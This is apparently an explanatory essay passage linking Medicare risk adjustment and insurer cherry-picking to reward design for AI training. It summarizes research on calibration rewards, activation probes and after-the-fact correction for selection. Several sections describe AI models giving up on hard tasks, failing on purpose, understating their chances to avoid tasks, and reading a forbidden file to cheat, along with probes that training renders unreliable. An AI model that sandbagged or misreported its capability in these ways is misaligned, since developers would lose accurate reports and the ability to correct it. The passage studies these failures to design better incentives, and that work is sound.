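Audits also do nothing about diagnoses that are true. Suppose 15 in every 100 people have a certain disease, but doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only 10 of them. Medicare fits its formula to those records, so the cost of the other five is already part of the basic payment for people without the diagnosis. A private plan that records all 15 cases makes its members look sicker than identical people in traditional Medicare, and it gets extra money for five people whose disease the basic payment already partly covers.

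The evaluator can ignore diagnoses that are easy to add, as Medicare does with some of them, but an insurer can then select members using whatever the formula leaves out. If a diagnosis is too easy to exaggerate for Medicare to pay for it, the insurer may still be able to use it to identify members to avoid.

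## Using an AI model's difficulty estimates in its own reward

Developers have better ways than Medicare does to find out what an agent knows about its cases. They can check an AI model's forecasts against thousands of outcomes, and they can read its activations without asking it anything. Several training methods already use difficulty estimates from these sources, but mostly to discourage bluffing, make training more stable or save computing time.

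### Scoring confidence alongside correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer a question and then state its confidence $r$ that the answer was right. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

$$y - (y-r)^2$$

This is the earlier combination of a reward for success and a squared penalty, with $k=1$. The model again does best by reporting its real chance of being right, $p$, which earns it $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. It still gains by succeeding more often, but also by getting easier tasks. A model that reports honestly earns an average of 0.64 on a task with an 80% chance of success and 0.16 on one with a 40% chance. That gap of 0.48 is larger than the 0.40 gap if the developer rewarded correctness alone.

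The method worked well against bluffing. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the paragraphs removed. The model got 62.1% of test questions right, compared with 63.0% for a version trained on correctness alone. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other version. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with a discrimination score of 0.69. The other version scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

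A developer could have got much of this information without asking the agent. A separate copy of the original model, trained to judge the finished answers of the version rewarded only for correctness, reached a discrimination of 0.66. On maths problems, this separate judge scored 0.78. The model trained to state its confidence scored 0.67, or 0.78 when it was first trained briefly on examples of reasoning about uncertainty. All these forecasts came after the answer, too late to help an agent choose its tasks.

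The reward includes a grade for the model's forecast, but the forecast is never subtracted from the outcome. The developer therefore learns how hard the model finds each task without adjusting the score for it.

### Rewards that make failing on purpose pay

Too large a penalty for inaccurate confidence can remove a model's reason to try to answer correctly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards of $f(r)$ for a right answer and $g(r)$ for a wrong one, where $r$ is the model's reported confidence. If honest reporting maximizes the average reward, that average rises with the chance of success, $p$, at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. The model therefore always has a reason to try only if the reward for a right answer is never lower than the reward for a wrong answer given with the same confidence.

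Damani and colleagues' reward passes this test, but doubling its penalty would make it fail. An honest model with probability $p$ of answering correctly would then earn $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. In that case, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward on questions like those in Damani and colleagues' study. The table shows the share it answered correctly.

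| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under the doubled penalty, the model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones. Tan and colleagues also found responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. A reward can unintentionally teach a model to give up on hard questions, and these results are better evidence of that than the unfinished maths answers in the Skywork experiment.

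The effect was inconsistent, however. On one set of maths problems the doubled penalty made almost no difference, even on hard problems that the model solved only about 32% of the time. On another set the model gave up on every problem. The 50% cutoff was the same for every question, and the researchers already knew which questions were hard, so the model didn't need private knowledge to behave this way, and its behaviour isn't residual selection.

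Tan and colleagues call a reward safe only if an honest model receives more reward as its chance of success rises. Easier questions also raise that chance, so a safe reward is always higher for an honest model on easier questions.

### Value functions

Many reinforcement learning methods use a *value function* to estimate how much reward the model can expect on a task, and subtract that estimate from the actual reward as a baseline. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method than GRPO, a second network called a critic makes the estimate. The critic is often as large as the model and has to keep learning as the model changes.

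*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic with a *probe*, a simple predictor that takes the model's own activations as input. The model attempts each task twice. The probe predicts the expected reward from activations at the end of the task description and the end of the reasoning, along with how uncertain the model was about each next word.

The method scored slightly better than its rivals on average over 17 benchmarks.

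| Source of the baseline | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations, two attempts per task | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Reward of the other attempt, two attempts per task | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| Group average (a variant of GRPO), eight attempts per task | 56.8 | 48.0 |

The probe's reading of each of the two attempts sets the baseline for the other. If an attempt set its own baseline, a success that looked likely to fail halfway through would earn more credit than one that looked promising, so training would distort the estimates by favouring reasoning that looks pessimistic. When Choi and colleagues let attempts set their own baselines, the average score on maths benchmarks was 40.7, compared with 50.1 for the full method. This shows that a biased baseline does harm, but they didn't test whether the model had learned to look pessimistic.

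Like other baselines, the probe's estimate makes learning more stable but doesn't discourage attempts at hard tasks. It would become a risk adjustment if the developer subtracted it only from the reward for attempts and gave zero reward for declining. The model could then gain only by acting on differences in difficulty that the probe couldn't detect.

A value function can also rely only on what can be observed from outside the agent. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates an agent's chance of success on a new question before it starts, using the question and a record of the agent's past successes and failures. Across three models, the predictor's discrimination during the first pass through the training questions was 0.88–0.89, compared with 0.64–0.73 for a standard value model trained alongside the agent. Over all of training, the predictor's range was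 0.88–0.91 and the standard model's was 0.83–0.90.

An outside predictor with a good record can therefore match or beat a conventional critic. Nobody has compared V0 with a probe like Choi and colleagues', so it isn't clear what the agent's activations would add. V0's developers used its predictions to decide how many attempts to spend on each question, not to set rewards.

### Forecasts made before the attempt

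In *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, Kim, Jang and Yang (2025) had a model forecast its own success rate on each maths problem. The model attempted each problem 16 times and, in separate runs, made 8 forecasts. Each attempt earned a reward for a right answer, and each forecast earned a reward based on how accurately it predicted the success rate, the length of a correct solution and the concepts that solution would use.

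Under ordinary GRPO, the model kept predicting a success rate above 80% when the real rate was much lower. With the forecasting reward, its predictions fell sharply over the first 80 updates and then followed its real success rate. Maths scores also improved. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 51.2% under GRPO, though the forecasts of length and concepts contributed to that gain.

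The reward for predicting the success rate can favor a forecast other than the model's honest estimate, a flaw that would matter for risk adjustment. The reward is $0.01^{|p-r|}$, where $p$ is now the share of attempts that succeeded and $r$ is the forecast. Suppose the model assigns a 60% chance to solving a problem every time and a 40% chance to never solving it. Its expected success rate is 60%, but forecasting 60% would give an expected reward of about 0.12, while forecasting 100% would give about 0.60. A squared penalty would make the expected success rate the best forecast.

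A faster version of the method skips problems when the model consistently forecasts that it will always succeed or always fail. This version reached GRPO's performance 1.28 times as fast. But a model could avoid a task by falsely forecasting certain failure, and the developer would have no result to check the forecast against. The developer could deter this by making the model attempt a random sample of the skipped problems.

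Other methods use predicted difficulty to decide which tasks the model practises. *DARE* (2026) gives most weight to tasks with a predicted success rate near 50%. It compares several ways to make the prediction, including the model's uncertainty over the first words of an answer and a small outside model that uses results on similar tasks. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) found that training was less effective when it aimed for a success rate of 30% or 70% instead of 50%. Lugoloobi and colleagues used activation readings to send each problem to a suitable model, and matched their best single model on a maths benchmark at 70% lower cost.

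These methods use the agent's knowledge, or an outsider's estimate of it, to assign tasks. They do not change the reward for each task, so a model that could choose its own tasks would have as much to gain from selection as before.

### Separating the forecast from the attempt

Kim and colleagues' use of separate runs suggests a way around the problem of the agent that always reports zero. One copy of the model could forecast its chance of success and be rewarded only for accuracy. Another copy could attempt the task and receive its outcome minus that forecast as its reward. The copies share the same weights, but each run gets credit only for its own reward, so the forecasting copy gains nothing by understating its chance of success.

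Subtracting an honest forecast would be unfair to a skilled surgeon, because the forecast already includes the surgeon's skill. This matters much less in training, because each update still favours whatever led to success. If the forecast is 40%, a success gets a reward of 0.6 and a failure gets −0.4. Once the model's success rate and the forecast have both risen to 50%, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. The average reward would be useless for comparing two models, but the developer can compare them on a separate test.

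The table shows what this does to selection when the risk model predicts 60% for every task and declining earns nothing.

| Amount subtracted from an attempt | Average reward, 80% task | Average reward, 40% task |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model's prediction of 60% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Separate forecasts of 70% and 50% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Accurate separate forecasts of 80% and 40% | 0 | 0 |
| The attempting copy's own forecast, shaded to zero | 0.8 | 0.4 |

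If the forecasts are accurate, the model has no reason to prefer the easier task, but it also has no reason to attempt either task. A bonus of 0.05 for each attempt would give it a reason to attempt them, even if the forecasts were up to 5 points too high.

This arrangement would bring the model's private knowledge into the developer's adjustment, but only the part that the forecasting copy can express. A model that understood how its training worked might also fail on purpose so that later forecasts would be lower, like the Soviet factory that held back output to keep its target low. Ordinary updates wouldn't reinforce this behavior, because the benefit would go to later runs.

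### Whether the signal survives

A model's stated confidence can become unreliable even when training doesn't reward the model for distorting it, as happened when Damani and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. Rewarding accurate confidence can cause other distortions. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only that, the model's success rate fell almost to zero. A model can easily make its forecasts accurate by predicting failure and then failing.

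A model's activations may hold information missing from its statements. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes reading a small set of a model's internal values predicted success better on average than its stated confidence did. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes models that gave the same verdict on everything after reinforcement learning, although a probe fixed before training could still read the truth from their activations. But in Damani and colleagues' study, a probe on the final layer of the model rewarded only for correctness had a discrimination of 0.55 on the paragraph questions, compared with 0.69 for confidence that had been rewarded in training.

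Neither of those probes affected the reward. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested probes that do. In one experiment, a model had to combine numbers to reach a target it knew only roughly, while a forbidden file contained the exact target. A probe scored signs of cheating, and the researchers subtracted that score from the reward. In another experiment, they used probes to discourage harmful answers.

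They compared two ways of using the probe. One treated its score as a plain number, so training could lower it only by changing what the model wrote. The other also let the training algorithm backpropagate through the probe and adjust the activations directly. The table shows how well the probes worked.

| | Accuracy at detecting cheating | Discrimination for harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
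| Original probe, after training with its score as a plain number | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Original probe, after training through the probe | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| New probe, fitted after training through the original | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

Training through the probe reduced cheating and harmful answers but made the original probe unreliable. After a longer run on one model, that probe scored harmful answers as safer than safe ones, with a discrimination of 0.30. A difficulty probe that failed the same way would subtract the most from the reward on the hardest tasks.

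Whether probes stay useful also depends on the training algorithm. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that probes remained useful after the model was trained on preferences between pairs of answers, but not after it was trained on example answers. Fitting new probes after training restored accuracy in both cases.

None of these experiments used a probe for difficulty, and the pressures on such a probe would be different. A reading taken at the end of the task description, before the model writes anything, is the same for every attempt at that task. If the developer uses it as a plain number, no attempt can earn extra credit by making the task look harder. A reading taken during the work varies between attempts, so it needs a safeguard such as Choi and colleagues' swap.

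Even an early reading will drift as the model learns, so the developer has to keep refitting the probe. Choi and colleagues refitted theirs at every update, and it stayed about as accurate throughout training. But their model attempted every task. If a model could decline tasks, the developer would have results only for those it accepted, and refitting on those could introduce selection bias into the probe. Medicare has this problem when it refits its formula to people whom private plans haven't enrolled.

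### An experiment on selection

Nobody appears to have tested whether putting a model's own difficulty estimates into its reward reduces selection. Tan and colleagues came closest, but their reward encouraged the model to give up on any question it would probably fail, whatever the evaluator had predicted.

A developer could start by making half the tasks harder in a way the risk model doesn't account for, such as by requiring the unfamiliar library from the earlier example. The risk model would predict a 60% chance of success on every task, but the real chance would be 40% on tasks that use the library and 80% on the rest. The AI model could decline any task for a reward of zero, and would get a small bonus for each task it attempted.

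The developer would train several copies of the model, each with a different amount subtracted from its attempts:

- the risk model's prediction
- a forecast that the model makes in the same run
- a forecast from a separate run that earns a reward only for accuracy
- a reading of activations at the end of the task description, from a probe that the developer keeps refitting
- a forecast from an equally capable outside model with a record of the agent's results

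As a control, one more copy would have the risk model's prediction subtracted whether it attempted the task or declined.

The developer would also make each copy attempt a random sample of the tasks it had declined, without using those results to update the model. About 400 of these attempts would be enough to estimate the success rate on declined tasks to within 5 percentage points. The developer could also train the probe on these attempts, if it weighted them to represent all the declined tasks.

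If the copy scored against the risk model learned to decline the library tasks and the copy with separate forecasts didn't, the adjustment would have worked. The developer should also check success on all tasks, because a copy might keep its forecasts accurate by failing on purpose. If a copy's forecasts fell while its success rate stayed the same, it would be understating its chances. If the outside model's forecasts reduced selection just as well, the developer wouldn't need the agent's own estimates.

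A planted library is an easy test, since a developer who knows about it could add it to the risk model. The experiment would be more informative on long tasks with nothing planted, where the developer doesn't know what information the AI model has.

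## Limiting selection without the agent's knowledge

An evaluator can also limit selection without learning anything from the agent, either by taking away the agent's choice of cases or by changing the payment so that the agent gains less from picking favorable ones. Health economists developed several of these methods for insurers and hospitals, and some suit AI models better than others.

### Assigning cases and counting all of them

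The most direct method is to assign cases at random and score the agent on every one, including any it declines. In the earlier example, the risk model gives each of 100 tasks a 60% chance of success, but half actually have an 80% chance and the other half have a 40% chance.

| | Agent attempts all 100 | Agent attempts only the 50 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 40 |
| Expected successes on tasks attempted | 60 | 30 |
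| Score per task attempted | 0 | +20 points |
| Expected successes on tasks assigned | 60 | 60 |
| Score per task assigned | 0 | −20 points |

If declined tasks count as failures, the 20-point gain from selection becomes a 20-point loss. Random assignment matters too, because an agent that has to take every case it receives might still influence which ones arrive, as private Medicare plans do with their advertising. Even with random assignment, a batch of 100 tasks typically contains about 5 more or fewer easy ones than average, which changes the expected number of successes by 2. But the agent can't exploit this variation, and it matters less as the number of tasks grows.

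A health department could do something similar by scoring hospitals on everyone who arrives with a heart attack, whether or not they have surgery. The score would then be less informative about surgery, since few of these patients have it. At the bypass rate in Dranove and colleagues' study, detecting an improvement in surgery would take roughly 60 times as many patients as it would among bypass patients alone.

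### The pressure to attempt everything

Counting declined tasks as failures also pushes agents to attempt tasks they should decline. Suppose a failed attempt does as much harm as a success does good, perhaps because the user relies on broken code, and declining does neither. Attempting all 100 tasks produces 60 successes and 40 failures, a net benefit of 20. Attempting only the easy ones produces 40 successes and 10 failures, a net benefit of 30.

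The evaluator can allow for this by using the common scheme of 1 for a success, 0 for declining and −1 for a failure, and subtracting the expected score of 0.2 for every assigned task. The agent then scores highest by declining the hard tasks, and its gain matches the harm it prevents. But the evaluator has to know how bad a failure is compared with a refusal.

Assigning a case doesn't make the agent try hard at it, either. The customer-service provider earns $1 per resolved complaint and spends 30 cents on a proper attempt, so it loses an average of 10 cents on a proper attempt with a 20% chance of success. If the contract forbids refusals, the provider can send a stock reply that costs 1 cent and never works. The company would have to charge the provider more than 45 cents for each unresolved complaint to make a proper attempt the better choice.

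In AI training, the developer usually assigns the tasks, so counting refusals takes almost no extra work. Comparing repeated attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, also removes most of the effect of hidden difficulty. The remaining danger is selection within a task, such as answering an easier version of the question, so the checker has to test the answer against the task as the developer set it.

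In deployment, users usually decide which system gets which task. A company with two AI providers could split its complaints between them at random and count a complaint as unresolved if it comes back. A customer with one provider and a few unusual jobs can't randomize in this way.

### Overpaying for what the record shows

An evaluator that can't assign cases can change what it pays for them. Most risk adjustment pays an insurer the expected cost of a person with a given record. *Optimal Risk Adjustment in Markets with Adverse Selection* (Glazer and McGuire 2017, first published in 2000) instead treats risk adjustment as a set of taxes and subsidies on the people an insurer enrolls. In that case, the payment for a diagnosis should depend on how the payment changes the insurer's behaviour, even if it then predicts cost less accurately.

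*Risk adjustment in health care markets* (Ellis, 2007) explains the idea with a population split equally between healthy people and diabetics. Healthy people cost $\alpha$ a year and see only general practitioners. Diabetics cost $\alpha+\beta$ and also see specialists. Half of the diabetics have the diagnosis on record, and no healthy person does.

An insurer can't refuse diabetics, but it can offer poor specialist care so that they go elsewhere. To prevent this, the evaluator pays $\alpha$ for a person without the diagnosis and $\alpha+2\beta$ for a person with it. The table uses $4,000 for $\alpha$ and $6,000 for $\beta$.

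| | Cost | Conventional payment | Insurer's profit | Optimal payment | Insurer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $4,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Diabetic without a recorded diagnosis | $10,000 | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $4,000 | −$6,000 |
| Diabetic with a recorded diagnosis | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $16,000 | $6,000 |
| Average diabetic | $10,000 | $8,000 | −$2,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

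The evaluator pays the same total under both formulas. The insurer loses $2,000 on the average diabetic under the conventional formula and gains from driving diabetics away, but it breaks even on both groups under the optimal formula.

The method requires the visible signal to be more common among the costly people. If $\gamma_H$ is the share of diabetics with the diagnosis on record and $\gamma_L$ the share of healthy people with it, the extra payment has to be

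$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma_H-\gamma_L}$$

With shares of 50% and zero, the payment is $2\beta$, or $12,000. If the record identified only 10% of diabetics, the payment would be $60,000. If the diagnosis were equally common in both groups, no payment would work. Ellis notes that the evaluator may not know these shares, and that even serious diagnoses are unreliable signals. Fewer than 75% of people with a code for a condition such as diabetes or multiple sclerosis in one year have it again the next.

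Overpaying also makes it more profitable to record diagnoses. In the example, recording one more diabetic's diagnosis raises the insurer's payment by $12,000, compared with $4,000 under the conventional formula. Chan's *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals* extends the theory to insurers that keep members for several years and can influence what the records show. Chan concludes that recalculating payments every year can penalize prevention, because an insurer that keeps its members healthy then receives less for them.

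A more basic limit is that the insurer must treat diabetics with and without the diagnosis alike. If it could attract those with the diagnosis and avoid those without, it would gain $6,000 on each of the first group and avoid a $6,000 loss on each of the second. Under the conventional formula, it would gain nothing on the first group and lose $4,000 on each of the second. According to Ellis, economists disagree about the best payments because they differ on this assumption. Glazer and McGuire assume that an insurer can't vary its services according to a member's recorded diagnosis, whereas in another model by Ma it can.

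This makes the method a poor fit for AI models, which normally see each task before deciding whether to take it. A model could accept the easy tasks that pay generously and decline the hard ones that don't. The surgeon who operated only on patients with a 4% risk could exploit any such formula too, because all the patients had the same record. The method suits a company that sells an AI service, chooses which kinds of customer to attract, and then has to handle whatever those customers send.

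### Sharing the cost

*Reimbursing Health Plans and Health Providers* (Newhouse 1996) describes a trade-off between selection and efficiency. A fixed payment gives a provider reason to avoid waste, but also to avoid sick people. A provider paid a fee for each service has little reason to do either. Newhouse cites research on three common procedures in the American fee-for-service system, which found that between a sixth and a third of those performed either didn't help patients or harmed them.

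Newhouse argues that neither extreme is likely to be best, and considers a mixture of the two. Suppose an insurer bears a share $b$ of each member's costs. If $F$ is the fixed payment and $C$ the actual cost, its profit is

$$bF + (1-b)C - C = b(F-C)$$

An insurer that bears only half the cost makes half as much profit on a member who is cheaper than predicted. It also keeps only half of each dollar it saves by working more efficiently. As in the earlier menu of contracts, the table assumes that saving an amount $x$ takes effort worth $x^2/40$.

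| Share of costs the insurer bears | Profit from a member who costs 10 less than predicted | Savings the insurer makes per member | Savings minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the fixed share of the payment from 100% to 90% cuts the profit from selection by a tenth but the net benefit of efficiency by only a hundredth. The efficiency loss is small because the last savings an insurer makes take almost as much effort as they are worth. The exact numbers depend on the assumed cost of effort, but the reason for moving at least slightly away from a pure fixed payment applies more generally.

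The formula also shows that the share of costs the insurer bears doesn't change which people are profitable. If selection is free, the insurer will therefore select just as much as before, though at less cost to the evaluator. Mixed payment reduces selection only when selecting is costly. Suppose avoiding an unprofitable member saves an insurer $4,000 under a fixed payment but takes $1,500 of marketing. Selection stops being worthwhile once the insurer bears less than 37.5% of the member's costs.

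In AI training, a model usually faces no penalty for declining a task, so halving the risk-adjusted reward would do very little to limit selection. Under GRPO it would have no effect, because the method divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would also halve. A bonus for each attempt would work better, like the fee that led the agent in the earlier example to take every task.

A company could pay an AI provider partly for results and partly for computing costs. If it pays 50 cents for each resolved complaint and half of the 30-cent cost of each attempt, the provider still makes money only on complaints with more than a 30% chance of success. If it raises the payment for each resolved complaint to 75 cents, the cutoff falls to 20%. Paying for computing also gives the provider less reason to limit its use, much as fee-for-service payment gave doctors less reason to limit care.

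### Why better prediction may not be enough

Braverman and Chassang (2021), in *Data-Driven Incentive Alignment in Capitation Schemes*, doubt that more detailed records would let Medicare predict costs well enough to stop selection. As records become more detailed, fewer patients share the same one, so Medicare has too few past bills to know what each kind of patient costs.

In a dollar version of their example, patients come in pairs of types whose records differ in one detail. One type costs $0 or $10,000 and the other costs $10,000 or $20,000, with equal probability in each case. Nobody knows in advance which type is the cheap one. The government and a private insurer each have one past bill for each type. A $10,000 bill could come from either type, but any other bill shows which type is cheap, so each side has a 75% chance of knowing.

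If the government pays $10,000 for everyone, the insurer enrolls only the cheap type whenever it can identify that type from its own bills. This costs the government $1,875 per person in the population. If the government instead sets payments using its detailed records, it gets 75% of the pairs right. The insurer can still exploit the pairs where its own bills are informative and the government's records aren't, which costs the government $469 per person, three-quarters less than under the flat payment.

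The loss would shrink further if the government had more past bills for each type. Braverman and Chassang prove that the efficiency loss is at most proportional to the average of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of past patients of a given type. Their pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on $n$ staying small. It also depends on types having little in common, as in the example, where nothing learned about one pair helps with another. Real patients with similar records tend to have similar costs, so a good model can learn from people whose records don't match exactly. However, the more accurate model that Shenfeld and colleagues built for Medicare removed only a small part of the simulated overpayment.

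AI tasks can be an extreme case of the same problem. The prompt may contain everything that makes a task hard, but the developer may never have seen another task like it.

### Correcting the payment afterwards

Braverman and Chassang propose using detailed records to measure selection after it has happened. The government first pays a simple rate based on a few characteristics. It then checks which types the insurer enrolled unusually often. Finally, it uses a separate set of bills the insurer had not seen to check whether those types cost less than the simple rate.

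The same calculation works for the 100 tasks. Suppose the 50 hard tasks use an unfamiliar software library, which the records mention but the risk model ignores. For each task $i$ in the pool, let $w_i$ be that type's share of the agent's tasks divided by its share of the pool, minus 1. Let $d_i$ be the success rate of other, average agents on that type, minus the risk model's prediction. The estimated gain from selection is

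$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i d_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks in the pool. An agent that takes only the 50 easy tasks has a $w$ of 1 for these and −1 for the library tasks. The separate results give a $d$ of 20 points for the easy tasks and −20 for the library tasks. Every product is 20, so the evaluator subtracts 20 points and the agent's gain disappears.

The separate results can be very noisy. In the example with pairs, one new bill for a cheap patient is either $0 or $10,000, so the estimate of the insurer's gain is either $10,000 or $0. The average estimate is $5,000, which is the correct figure. When the government sets payments in advance from noisy estimates, the insurer can pick the people whose costs the government has overestimated. Here the insurer must choose before seeing the errors, so they cancel out on average.

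The correction still allows useful specialization. An insurer that is good at helping people quit smoking can enroll more smokers without penalty, as long as the simple rate accounts for smoking and the smokers it enrolls are typical. Braverman and Chassang prove that under these rules the insurer does best by selecting only where it has a real advantage. The government also has no reason to misreport the separate bills, because false figures don't change the average correction for an insurer with a typical mix of patients.

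This guarantee has demanding conditions, the most important being that the records contain everything that predicts a patient's cost. If a surgeon notices that a patient gets breathless on the stairs but nobody records it, the method treats that patient as the same type as a fitter one and misses any selection based on the breathlessness. The method therefore works against an agent that makes better use of the records, but not against one that has information outside them.

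The simplest version also requires everyone to know in advance which characteristics give the insurer a real advantage. A more general version lets the insurer name them, but the guarantee weakens as the insurer gets more options. Suppose the insurer can split patients into two groups using any one recorded characteristic, and the government has representative data on 48 million people. The proven limit on the government's average loss is then about 0.24% of the largest possible bill, or about $1,200 per person if that bill is $500,000. The real loss could be far smaller, but the limit is not very reassuring when a few people have very large bills.

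A developer can meet some of these conditions more easily than Medicare can. It can keep results secret until the model has chosen its tasks, and it can produce new results by running other models. It can also avoid sorting tasks into types by giving the tasks the model chose to an earlier, frozen copy of it. If the copy succeeds on 80% of them when the risk model predicted 60%, the tasks were 20 points easier than predicted, and only the newer model's success above 80% is improvement.

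### Sending some cases to another agent

In deployment, an evaluator often can't have two agents do the same job. For insurance, Braverman and Chassang mention the alternative of sending a random fraction of the patients a private plan selects back to the public plan and seeing what they cost. This would reveal selection even when it is based on facts missing from the records. They point out that patients would probably object, and that the public plan might misreport its costs.

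Customers may care much less about which AI system handles a complaint. A company could let a provider's system accept complaints and then divert one in ten, at random, to a reference system of average skill. The reference system's success rate would indicate how easy the accepted complaints were. With 400 diverted complaints and a success rate of about 80%, the company could estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points. The company would then score the provider on how far its system outperformed the reference system.

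The provider would still gain by choosing complaints that it handles better than the reference system does, but that is useful specialization. The diverted customers might get worse service, and the company would have to pay for the reference system. The company would also have a reason to choose an unusually strong reference system, which would make the complaints look easy and reduce what it owes. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing on the reference system before the contract starts.
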